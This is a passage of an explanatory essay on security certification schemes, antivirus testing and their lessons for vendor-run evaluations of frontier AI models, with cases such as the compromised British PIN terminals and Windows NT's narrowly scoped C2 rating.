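# What security product certification and antivirus testing show about the limits of vendor-run AI evaluations

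## How security products are certified and how AI models are tested

In security certification, an examiner, usually an outside laboratory, checks a computer product against published requirements, and a product that meets them receives a public certificate. Governments created the main schemes because ministries cannot take apart every firewall or encryption chip they buy. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any kind of security product, while FIPS 140, a US standard, covers only the parts of a product that do the encryption. Antivirus testing is a separate practice in which private laboratories run competing programs against the same malicious files and publish the scores.

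In security certification and antivirus testing, the company that makes and sells the product (the vendor) has some say over the test. The certificates and scores are public and go back decades, so researchers can study how vendors have used that influence. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are now in a similar position. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, and choose which outsiders get early access. How well the security record applies to AI testing depends on the details of both, starting with who does what in an ordinary evaluation.

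### One Common Criteria evaluation

Common Criteria is based on an agreement among governments to accept each other's certificates. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and 18 more that accept certificates but don't issue them, including the United Kingdom and Israel. In each issuing country, a national body oversees the laboratories and reviews their work. This body and its rules are called a scheme. The American scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). *SoK* (Patel, 2026) explains that vendors need a certificate against NIAP's requirements to sell products for use in US national security systems. Patel evaluated products at a NIAP-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so the details of laboratory work below come from one person's experience of one scheme, though the steps themselves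 are in the published methodology.

A company that wants to certify a router begins by writing a Security Target, which states what the product does for security and what the laboratory will check. The Security Target also sets the boundary of the Target of Evaluation, and the evaluator takes whatever lies outside it on trust. If the vendor declares, for instance, that the customer's own directory server handles logins, secure login becomes an assumption and nobody tests it.

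Vendors rarely write their security requirements from scratch, because most common product categories have a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for that kind of product. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large computer analysis of Common Criteria documents, reports that a single vendor can write a profile but groups more commonly do. NIAP requires "exact conformance", meaning the Security Target must contain every requirement in the Protection Profile and no others.

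Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as reject an expired credential. Assurance requirements specify how much evidence the vendor must provide and how thoroughly the evaluator must examine the product. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a testing laboratory's guide, defines an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) as a predefined set of assurance requirements, on a scale from 1 to 7. A high level means that the evaluator examined the vendor's claims more thoroughly, but those claims may be modest. The level is therefore not a security score, though people often misread it as one. The US scheme has replaced the levels with exact conformance, while other schemes still use them.

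Next the vendor hires a laboratory from the scheme's list, which can be short. The Canadian scheme's list, on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, has two. An evaluator unpacks the router and follows the vendor's manual to reach the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. The evaluator then tests the device against its Security Target. In one of Patel's examples, the Security Target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator tries each one and finds that the device accepts only nine. In another, the evaluator builds a chain of digital credentials with a deliberate break in it, and the device accepts the chain. Such a mismatch halts work on the requirement until the vendor changes the product or amends the Security Target. Patel says these false claims are seldom intentional and more often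 arise because someone copied the document from an older product.

The laboratory also searches for vulnerabilities and records the evidence for every verdict in an Evaluation Technical Report. The national body's reviewers read that report, question the laboratory where the evidence doesn't seem to support a verdict, and issue the certificate. The public gets the certificate, the Security Target and a summary called the certification report. The Evaluation Technical Report stays private, so outsiders can see what the vendor claimed and that the product passed, but not most of the evidence behind the verdicts.

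The process takes months, sometimes years, and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Janovsky and colleagues found 1,631 active certificates on the official portal and another 3,725 in its archive.

### What the certificate covers

A Common Criteria certificate means only that an accredited laboratory used the common methodology to examine a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national body reviewed the work.

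A certified product may still have vulnerabilities. The certificate does not cover features outside the evaluation boundary, other settings or the next software release, and Patel points out that a product can be certified even if no evaluator looked at its most popular features. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and tells buyers to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin too. It still recommends certified products because, it says, they lower the risk of compromise.

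Because a certificate covers only specific versions, fixing a flaw can mean moving to an uncertified one. In October 2026 the Canadian Centre warned of flaws in a certified build of NetScaler, a network gateway made by Citrix, and advised users to install a later build, which has no certificate. It was the Centre's fourth such notice about NetScaler that year.

"Certified" also means more to a buyer than "evaluated", largely because a national body has reviewed the laboratory's work. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, describe card-payment terminals that British banks presented as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A laboratory had assessed the terminals against a profile that the banking industry had written. But nobody had filed the laboratory's report with GCHQ, the agency then in charge of the British scheme, and GCHQ disclaimed all responsibility when researchers broke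 into the devices.

### FIPS 140: algorithms first, then modules

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and protect the encryption keys. A module may be a chip, a software library or a complete device. A programme set up in 1995 and run jointly by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security checks modules against the standard. US federal agencies that need encryption for sensitive information must use a validated module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats unvalidated encryption as no protection, as if the data were in plain text. This gives vendors a strong reason to obtain a certificate, whatever they think of its technical worth.

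The current edition, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of increasing strictness. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) lists the areas it covers, including interfaces, authentication, self-tests and physical security. The levels differ most plainly in physical security. In the 2001 edition, whose certificates were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, a level 1 module needed only production-grade parts. Level 2 added seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. At level 3, the module had to try to stop an intruder, for example with circuitry that erases the keys when someone opens the cover. At level 4, it also had to detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. Unlike a higher EAL, which requires closer examination of the product, a higher FIPS level therefore requires the vendor to build a stronger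 product.

A module has to pass two separate checks. The first tests its algorithms, the mathematical procedures for scrambling or signing data. The vendor declares what its implementation can do, a NIST server generates inputs to match, and the server compares the implementation's outputs with the right answers. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* page explains that this testing is entirely "black-box", meaning that NIST never receives the implementation. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. A pass is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show where the device keeps its keys or who can read them, so NIST requires algorithm validation before module validation and doesn't accept it as a substitute.

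The second check concerns the module as a whole. The vendor defines the module's boundary, much as it would in a Security Target, and chooses an accredited laboratory to test it. The laboratory reads the documentation and source code and runs the prescribed tests. If something fails, the vendor corrects it and resubmits the module before the laboratory sends its report to the government reviewers, who can penalise a laboratory for submitting a module that does not conform. The reviewers send back questions, often technical ones, until they are satisfied. NIST then posts the module on a public list. Vendors decide whether to appear on the separate public lists of modules still under test or review, so a product that never passes can leave no public record.

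NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also enforce rules to keep the laboratories independent. A laboratory may not test a module that it designed or coded, or in which it has a financial interest, and its management must be separate from the vendor's. It may compile some of the required documents from the vendor's existing material if it tells the reviewers. Any change to a certified module outside a formal revalidation voids its certificate.

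Vendors' advertising is looser than these rules. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page lists claims that buyers will see but that don't count as validation: that a module is "designed for compliance", that it has been independently tested to FIPS 140, or that it uses approved algorithms with algorithm certificates. The Centre accepts only a claim of completed validation with a certificate number. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover the module's supply chain or the vendor's reliability, because the standard has no requirements about either.

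### Antivirus tests

No government body stands behind antivirus tests. The laboratories devise their own methods and publish their own rankings, mostly of products already on sale.

AV-TEST, a German institute, tested 31 security products for homes and businesses on Windows 11 in January and February 2026, according to its *Virenschutz unter Windows 11 für Privatanwender & Unternehmen (Januar/Februar 2026)* (2026). AV-TEST (2026) awards up to six points in each of three categories and gives its seal of approval to products that score at least 10 of the possible 18. The protection score measures success against malware, and the performance score measures the load the product puts on the computer. The usability score, according to a 2026 AV-TEST result sheet, draws on false warnings and wrongful blocking while the tester installs and uses legitimate software.

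False alarms need a separate score because a program that flagged every file would catch all malware but be useless. Measuring them takes some effort because the tester needs a collection of harmless files that resembles what people have on their machines, as well as one of malicious files.

The other long-standing testers are AV-Comparatives, in Austria, and Virus Bulletin, in Britain. *AV-TEST vs AV-Comparatives vs SE Labs* (Watanabe, 2026), a guide on a consumer website, lists separate AV-Comparatives tests for real-world protection, detection of malware files, speed and advanced attacks. Virus Bulletin runs the VB100, a pass-or-fail certification that tests whether a product detects malware without flagging clean files.

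Money for antivirus testing comes largely from the companies whose products are tested, though not as a simple fee for testing. AV-Comparatives doesn't charge vendors to enter its main public test series, but it sells them feedback on their results and the right to use its logo in marketing. It labels commissioned tests with the client's name. AV-Comparatives says on its *Fee structure* page that the fees don't influence results and that all major testers earn money this way. An outside auditor checks the company's management system every year, which gives some reassurance about its procedures but cannot show that it would publish a result that might lose it a large customer.

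The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a membership body of vendors and testers, writes rules for testing but does not test products itself. Its *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), first adopted in 2008, contains ten principles, including that testers should treat every product equally, publish their methods, use enough samples for meaningful results, and balance detection against false alarms. AMTSO regards payments from vendors to testers as common and not unethical in themselves, and it encourages testers to disclose them when they are significant. It also has a formal test standard and tracks whether individual tests comply.

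### How developers test AI models

Most testing of AI models happens inside the companies that build them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a typical process in two stages. First, internal staff measure whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

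The main public product of this work is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the model, its tests, the results and the safeguards. Like a Security Target in Common Criteria, a system card sets out what the company claims about its product, and like a certification report, it gives the outcome of the examination. Under Common Criteria, those two documents have different authors, and a national body writes the certification report. The developer writes the whole system card, although it may include findings from outside testers.

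Some outsiders test models before release, when the developer gives them access. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three uses for these testers. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They can try different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance in classified fields. After release, anyone with an account can run tests, but only on the public version of the model.

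The Forum acknowledges that this practice is young. Few organisations can do the work, and assessors' results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist for tests of dangerous abilities. The Forum also represents the developers, and its account leaves them to decide when outside testing happens and how deep it goes. Buyers have no equivalent of the Protection Profile to help them compare two system cards, and there is no public list of certified models.

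### Who runs the test and who pays for it

"Independent testing" can mean several things. In a *vendor-run* test, the company designs the test, carries it out and reports the result. In a *vendor-paid* test, the vendor chooses and pays an outside laboratory to do the work. In an *independently funded* test, someone else pays, such as a magazine that commissions a comparison for its readers or a government institute working on a public budget. A *third-party* test is any test by an organisation other than the vendor, whoever pays for it.

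| | Who tests | Who pays | Who sets the requirements | Who reviews the tester's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratory that the vendor picks | Vendor | Protection Profile, or the vendor's own Security Target | National body |
| FIPS 140 | Accredited laboratory that the vendor picks | Vendor | Government and international standards | NIST and the Canadian Centre |
| Public antivirus tests | Private laboratory | Largely vendors, through fees for services and logos | The laboratory, with AMTSO's rules as a guide | No government body |
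| AI developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer, for the most part | Outside assessors, if the developer invites them |

Antivirus tests fit the categories least well. A vendor does not choose the laboratory as a Common Criteria applicant does, and its product may be tested without it signing up. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists one such test, by another private laboratory. It covers eight products, and only two of the vendors had taken participant status. The laboratories still depend on the same vendors for income, so "vendor-paid" is more accurate than "independently funded".

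The security record therefore mostly covers tests that vendors paid outside laboratories to run, while AI developers mostly run the tests in their system cards themselves. Lessons from Common Criteria and antivirus laboratories apply to system cards only by inference. If vendors have managed to bend tests despite an outside laboratory, written requirements and a government reviewer, then a developer working without these checks has at least as much opportunity to do the same. Motives are harder to compare. A router company wants a certificate because it cannot make the sale without one, and it may not care what else the evaluation finds. An AI developer may run a test partly to find out whether its own model is safe to release, and a flattering result would not help it do that. But the developer also wants to release the model, and it publishes the result to customers and regulators.

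## When the vendor chooses and pays the tester

A company pays the Common Criteria laboratory that judges its product, and can take its next product to a competing laboratory. This gives the laboratory a business reason not to find too many faults, although it has a duty to find them and other people rely on its judgement. Outside testers of AI models face the same conflict of interest whenever the developer picks and pays them.

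A laboratory that would lose business by looking harder for flaws has a conflict of interest. It can keep its client happy without writing anything untrue, by asking fewer questions, accepting thinner evidence or finishing sooner. This differs from bribery, in which the vendor buys a particular false result and both sides hide the payment. An evaluation fee is legal and open, and the vendor normally owes it whatever the verdict. A conflict of interest also differs from incompetence, because training doesn't remove it. Training would help a tester who misses a flaw, with nothing to gain, because he doesn't know how to attack a tamper-proof case, but the laboratory with a conflict already knows how to look harder.

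The conflict can do damage even if everybody is honest. If every laboratory reports exactly what it finds but some test more thoroughly than others, vendors who want a quick certificate will drift towards the least thorough laboratories, which will then grow. An outsider who later finds a flaw in a certified product usually can't tell whether the laboratory went easy on a client, lacked the skill or was unlucky.

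### From the Ware Report to commercial laboratories

Under the earliest plans for certifying computer security, vendors would not have chosen the tester. In 1967 US defence officials set up a task force on protecting classified information in computers that many people used at once. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. The task force asked for a "technical agent" to work out how to certify such systems and then certify them. It suggested either an existing body such as the National Security Agency (NSA) or a new agency for the armed services that a contractor would staff and run.

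So the Ware Report allowed private contractors to test a system, as long as they worked for the department that ran it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) quotes the report's rule that experts "acting for the Responsible Authority" should inspect and test each system. That authority was the head of the department, who also decided how long and how thorough the tests should be. If the testers did a poor job, the department that had sent them would suffer for it.

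The US government kept this arrangement in its first formal scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book). NSA staff carried out Orange Book evaluations from 1985 to 2000, according to *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson 2020). A government user asked for a product, the NSA assigned people to examine it, and the taxpayer paid. The NSA had no commercial reason to please the vendor, but it also had little reason to hurry. Anderson and Fuloria write that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, which often took two to three years. By the time the evaluation ended, the product was well behind what ordinary businesses could buy. The Pentagon had hoped a common standard would enlarge the market for secure computers and bring prices down, but the certified products were always out of date, so the market stayed small and prices high.

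European governments instead used their own laboratories only for the highest grades under their Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Government-licensed commercial laboratories evaluated the rest, and the vendor arranged and paid for the work. Anderson says part of the aim was to help European defence contractors compete with American ones. After the Cold War, military budgets shrank and the allies merged their national schemes into Common Criteria, mostly drafted in 1994 and 1995. They adopted the European arrangement for all but the highest levels, hoping to get more kinds of products evaluated at lower cost.

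More products did get certified once vendors chose and paid the evaluator. Janovsky and colleagues count over 5,000 current and archived certificates, a number that is hard to imagine at the NSA's old pace. Murdoch and colleagues criticize the result but accept that there were good economic reasons for the change. But the change also took the choice of evaluator away from the party with the most to lose from a bad evaluation. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation", because vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

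### The race to the bottom

Anderson and Fuloria argue that competition among certifiers tends to lower standards. Customers paying for a pass go to whichever certifier gives it most easily, and stricter certifiers lose business until they relax their standards. They compare this to A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, which several companies sell. Schools choose the exams they think are easiest, and a company gains little from setting a harder one because universities don't want to favour one company's exam over another's. In 2007 the head of one of the companies admitted that declining standards were a problem.

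Common Criteria has the same feature. Because governments accept each other's certificates, a certificate from a lenient laboratory gives a vendor access to the same buyers as one from a demanding laboratory. The demanding laboratory therefore can't easily charge more for its extra work.

Competition doesn't always work this way. Anderson summarises a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a product's owner chooses a certifier, the certifier studies the product and may demand changes, and users decide whether to buy it. In most versions of the model, the owner picks one undemanding certifier and resists improving the product. Standards can rise when certifiers care more about users than the owner does, as when campaign groups compete to certify sustainable goods. They can also rise when the people who rely on a certificate pay extra for a strict one. Employers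 pay more for graduates of elite universities, for example, which gives those universities a reason to stay demanding.

American insurers set up what became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894 because they were worried about electrical fires, and it later began approving locks and alarms too. Such laboratories get much of their income from testing fees, but the insurers behind them also cover many of the losses from fires and burglaries. Anderson thinks this partly aligns their interests with the public's, but he finds that insurance laboratories in the United States have been reluctant to withdraw approvals as burglars' tools improve, while some in Germany have been willing to. Charging the manufacturer a fee doesn't ruin a test by itself, but it matters a great deal whether anyone with power over the laboratory loses money when the product fails.

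In information security, the buyer may not want strict testing. Anderson's example is a bank that buys certified equipment and later faces a customer who has lost money to fraud. The bank can tell the court that it followed industry standards, and the certificate supports that defence whether or not the equipment is secure. The bank therefore has no reason to insist on a strict laboratory. The customer does, but didn't buy the equipment or choose who tested it.

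Anderson and Fuloria's main example of the race comes from a dispute over digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours and speeds. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected to French proposals for these devices, which they considered insecure and which would have favoured French suppliers. The French side wrote a Protection Profile to suit its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government let the French win the argument in Brussels, which made roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in a laboratory that it had licensed itself.

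In this account, for which Anderson and Fuloria cite Anderson's own textbook, a sponsor went abroad to find a useful laboratory, and a regulator was unwilling to overrule its own licensee. The account doesn't establish whether the laboratory was lax. The evaluators were judging a requirements document, which could pass without any tachograph having to survive an attack.

Other evidence of a race to the bottom is mostly testimony. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain that this has lost them business. Anderson says that evaluations in Germany are reputed to be almost impossibly difficult, that the Netherlands is in the middle, and that laboratories in Spain and Hungary give their clients an easy time. A German evaluation might cost three times as much as a Hungarian one. He adds that nobody inside the system can say this publicly without causing a diplomatic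 incident. These claims are plausible and come from people with long experience of the schemes, but they are not measurements. A proper test would be to send the same flawed product to several laboratories and compare their verdicts.

### Shopping for a laboratory

Being able to choose among laboratories can help a vendor even when none of them lowers its standards. If each laboratory has an 80% chance of rejecting a seriously flawed product, and their verdicts are independent, a vendor that tries one laboratory has a 20% chance of a pass. Trying three raises the chance of at least one pass to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and trying ten raises it to about 89%. In general, if *n* laboratories each reject the product with probability *r*, the vendor gets at least one pass with probability 1 − *r*ⁿ.

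The buyer sees only the pass, not any earlier failures. If half of all products have the flaw, each laboratory misses it one time in five, and sound products always pass, then one certified product in six is flawed when every vendor gets one attempt. When vendors can try up to three laboratories, about one in three is flawed. The certificates become less informative even though the laboratories are just as careful.

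Laboratories' results are often not independent. Laboratories in one scheme follow the same published methodology and train their staff in similar ways, so they tend to catch and miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, four out of five flawed products might have a defect that every laboratory would find, and the fifth might have one that no laboratory would find. Each laboratory would still reject 80% of flawed products, but trying a second or third laboratory would not raise a flawed product's chance of passing above 20%.

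A vendor that knows which laboratory is most lenient can do better than the formula suggests. Suppose two laboratories reject the product 95% of the time and the third rejects it 50% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 80%, but a vendor that goes to the third laboratory first has a 50% chance of passing on its first attempt. If it passes, there are no earlier rejections for anyone to discover.

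This second kind of shopping fits Common Criteria better. Evaluations are slow and expensive, and a laboratory that finds a fault usually lets the vendor correct it, so few vendors would buy three complete evaluations in the hope that one laboratory makes a mistake. A vendor can compare laboratories much more cheaply before signing a contract, by asking about price, schedule and how much evidence they will want. It can also make the evaluation easier to pass by narrowing what the laboratory examines, whichever laboratory it hires.

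Some schemes limit how vendors can shop for a laboratory. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting machines, requires a manufacturer to choose one laboratory for each system and forbids switching midway. Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007) reports that the commission halted certification of a Sequoia Voting Systems system because the company had named iBeta as its lead laboratory but also had a contract with SysTest. The commission gave Sequoia 30 days to explain its contracts and release its testing information. SysTest replied that the practice had been acceptable when state officials ran certification. The commission's director of testing, Brian Hancock, wrote that "even the appearance of manufacturer influence over the testing process is unacceptable".

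The rule prevents a manufacturer from collecting several verdicts and keeping the best. It doesn't restrict the manufacturer's first choice of laboratory, so a company that already knows which laboratory is easiest can choose it and still comply.

### The PIN terminals

The best-documented failure in this area involves the card-payment terminals that British banks called "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the Chip and PIN system, the terminal sent the customer's PIN to the chip on the card, which checked it. British banks had issued cards that did not encrypt the PIN at this step. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. Anyone who tapped the line between card and terminal would therefore get the PIN and enough data to forge a magnetic-strip card, which would work in cash machines abroad and in some British ones.

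The terminal had to keep eavesdroppers off that line. Visa's approval scheme accepted a terminal if defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug would trigger detection, take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. APACS, the British banks' trade association, used a Protection Profile that required a terminal to detect a tapping device "with a high probability" or respond automatically so that no secrets escaped.

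In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece. Visa had approved both, and the Ingenico had also passed the APACS evaluation.

The Ingenico's designers had worked hard on its defences. Opening the case released an alarm switch, and one whole layer of the circuit board was a sensor mesh to detect drilling. But any user could open the compartment on the back for optional expansion cards, and the circuit board had unused holes about a millimetre wide. One of them carried the bank card's data signal. The researchers reached it by pushing a bent paperclip through a gap in the compartment wall. The tap left no mark on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted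 a 4 cm needle.

Either attack took minutes with some practice. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson estimate that the equipment for recording and analysing transactions cost a couple of hundred pounds. With the owner's consent, they also tapped a terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight* and extracted a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

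In November 2007, the researchers had sent a draft of their findings to the companies and agencies involved, asking for the evaluation reports and whether the laboratories responsible would lose their licences. Visa and Ingenico did not answer. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione business, pointed to the other organisations. APACS replied that it would leave the terminals in service. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods, and that very few British terminals had been compromised. It would not name the laboratory or release the report, because a non-disclosure agreement covered the evaluation.

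GCHQ, which had never reviewed the terminal, did not object to the word "evaluated" and would act only against a false claim of certification. APACS told the researchers that any decision about the laboratory's licence belonged to the national body that had granted it, but refused to say which country that was. So nobody outside the arrangement knew whom to complain to about the laboratory, which had approved a terminal that could be defeated with a paperclip.

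Money was only one cause of this failure. Drimer and colleagues also blame the requirements. They describe another attack, which they did not build, in which a thin circuit inside the card slot bypasses the terminal's defences. If it works, perhaps no cheap terminal could meet the Protection Profile, and the laboratory had an impossible job. The banks had their own reason to pretend that a cheap terminal could meet it, since using cards without encryption saved them about $1 per card across 70 million accounts. But an impossible standard doesn't explain why the evaluators missed, or accepted, an open compartment next to the data line. Because no national body reviewed the work, the case is weak evidence of how often full certification lets such a fault through. It is better evidence of how far a laboratory's licence can be trusted when the laboratory works outside the scheme that issued it.

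### Licences, reviewers and reputation

The designers of Common Criteria knew that vendors would shop around for a laboratory, so they had national bodies supervise the laboratories and gave those bodies the power to revoke a laboratory's licence. Reputation should also help, since a laboratory that passes bad products ought to lose the trust its business depends on.

Anderson and Fuloria wrote in 2009 that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities later appeared in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues said the same in 2012. In 2020 Anderson wrote of the European licensing system that withdrawal "never happened". Ross Anderson wrote or co-wrote all three works, so they are better read as one well-placed observer's knowledge over eleven years than as three separate searches. Since then, no laboratory seems to have publicly lost its licence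 for lax Common Criteria work, though a laboratory could give up its licence quietly. The question no longer arises in Britain, which stopped licensing laboratories in 2019 after its officials decided that Common Criteria was neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

Accreditors have acted against a laboratory in a neighbouring field, the testing of voting equipment. NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) is a letter to the same SysTest that had worked for Sequoia. Government observers at the laboratory had watched staff test voting equipment, apparently running some procedures for the first time. SysTest told them that its policy was to validate its test methods while testing customers' machines. Someone there had also given a client reason to believe that its equipment would pass, which SysTest called an isolated incident. NIST suspended the accreditation.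 The EAC suspended the laboratory three days later and lifted its suspension on 5 March 2009. Most of the complaints were about competence, but the assurance to the client is what one would expect from a conflict of interest.

The American Common Criteria scheme now has penalties short of revocation. Under an earlier rule from NIST (2008), a laboratory had to prove its proficiency again if a product failed two government oversight reviews. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) added a system modelled on penalty points for drivers:

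| Problem in the laboratory's work | Points |
|---|---|
| Poor project management, such as an out-of-date schedule | 1 |
| A technicality, such as missing documents or an incomplete report | 3 |
| A security-related fault, or an inaccurate description of the product | 5 |

A laboratory that collects 12 points within a two-year accreditation period faces suspension, so three serious faults are enough. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* page still describes the system. Officials may find a fixed points scale easier to enforce than a decision to end a laboratory's business, especially if they worry, as Drimer and colleagues suspect, about confidence in the scheme or about driving evaluation work abroad. However, government reviewers assign points for problems they notice in the evaluation evidence, so a laboratory that never thought of trying a paperclip could submit a complete and tidy report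 and collect none.

A more favourable explanation for the lack of revocations is that reviewers may catch weak work early and make the laboratory redo it. GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that its direct involvement in each certification counters any race to the bottom. Anderson himself says that a committee of European intelligence agencies kept evaluations of smartcards and similar devices honest for a while. Close supervision by people who understand the product can evidently work. But a scheme that tolerated careless laboratories would also have no revocations. Only figures on how often each laboratory misses known flaws could show whether a scheme corrects careless laboratories or tolerates them.

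Reputation looks weaker because it works only if buyers know who did the testing and care. In the PIN terminal case, even the researchers couldn't find out who the tester was. When the market did punish a company, it punished the vendor rather than the tester. In 2006 Shell removed Chip and PIN terminals from its British fuel stations after criminals had tampered with them, and the supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business and left the market. Antivirus laboratories have more to lose from a bad reputation, because they publish rankings under their own names and sell logos that would be worthless if nobody trusted them.

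### Taking the choice away from the vendor

Security certification has no controlled experiment on who should pick and pay the tester, but pollution control does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with that regulator, in which 233 of 473 plants were randomly chosen to follow new rules. For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59%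 did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This is strong causal evidence that auditors' terms of employment change what they report. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and central payment, because the repeat measurements and accuracy bonus were part of the same package.

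The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in security testing. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the readings, but if a second laboratory also finds no flaw in a router, both may have missed the same one. For equipment that the public has no choice but to rely on, Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward for every vulnerability that an outsider finds after evaluation, set at $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. According to Anderson, NASA used a similar incentive before launch on its crewed space flights, hiring contractors to search the software and paying them a bonus for each bug.

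## When the vendor decides what is examined

A vendor can get an easy evaluation even from a strict laboratory by giving it less to examine. Scoping means deciding what a test covers and what the tester takes for granted. Under Common Criteria, the vendor sets the scope in the Security Target. Similarly, an AI developer sets the scope when it decides which dangers to test for and which version of its model to test.

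Every evaluation must leave something out, and a wide scope causes trouble too. Patel describes vendors that put another company's software library inside the evaluation boundary and then couldn't produce its design documents, so the evaluation stalled. Narrowing the scope is honest when buyers don't depend on the omitted part or know that they must check it some other way, but it misleads when they do depend on that part and are unlikely to find out that nobody examined it. A vendor can mislead buyers this way without hiding anything, by describing the boundary accurately in a public Security Target that few buyers open and printing only the word "certified" in its brochure.

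Patel blames bad scoping on marketing staff who want to certify as much as possible and on consultants who look for the smallest claim that will pass. National reviewers sometimes object to the scope. Patel found in the revision history of a 2015 Canadian Security Target that the vendor had expanded the boundary to answer the certifiers' comments. In the history of a 2009 Security Target from the software company Red Hat, one revision removed requirements and a later one added components.

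A vendor can narrow an evaluation by assigning a security function to someone else, by assuming the product will be used among friendly people, or by leaving a component outside the evaluation's boundary. Two versions of Windows and an IBM encryption device show how each method works.

### Windows NT and the floppy drive

In July 1995 the NSA gave Microsoft's Windows NT a C2 rating, an Orange Book grade for systems that keep users out of files they have no right to and record their attempts to get in. That spring a consultant, Robert Wainright, had shown a conference audience in Washington how to get round both protections. He started a PC from a floppy disk and used commercial utilities to read, copy and delete protected files on the hard drive. Windows NT wasn't running, so it couldn't stop him or record what he did.

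Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) explains how Windows NT could have this weakness and still earn a C2 rating. The NSA said that no system could get the rating unless its software and hardware together prevented unauthorised booting from a floppy disk. Kenneth Moss, who led Microsoft's certification team, said the NSA had evaluated Windows NT on two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. He said the NSA tended to treat floppy drives as a matter of physical security, so administrators had to control access to the drive, the power switch and the computer's case.

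That division of labour made sense for a mainframe in a locked room, which is the kind of system the Orange Book was written for. It made less sense for desktop PCs, and the US Defense Department had bought nearly 100,000 copies of Windows NT in three years. A contractor hired by the Defense Information Systems Agency had reported in June that the floppy problem left Windows NT unable to provide the C2 protections. The agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, approved its installation anyway, relying on the rating even though the evaluation had not covered the computers involved. She said she hadn't known of the report's conclusions, and added, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters".

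Anderson and Fuloria give a starker account, in which the evaluation covered only diskless workstations, which have no storage of their own and are useful mainly as terminals for a server. Moss, who had worked on the evaluation, instead mentioned disabled floppy drives. The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) describes another restriction, that the rating held only while the computer stayed off a network. The three accounts disagree about the details, but in all of them the evaluated machine was more restricted than an ordinary office PC.

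Microsoft later widened the scope. Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating in December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* states that the evaluation covered six configurations, including the domain controllers that manage logins across a network.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

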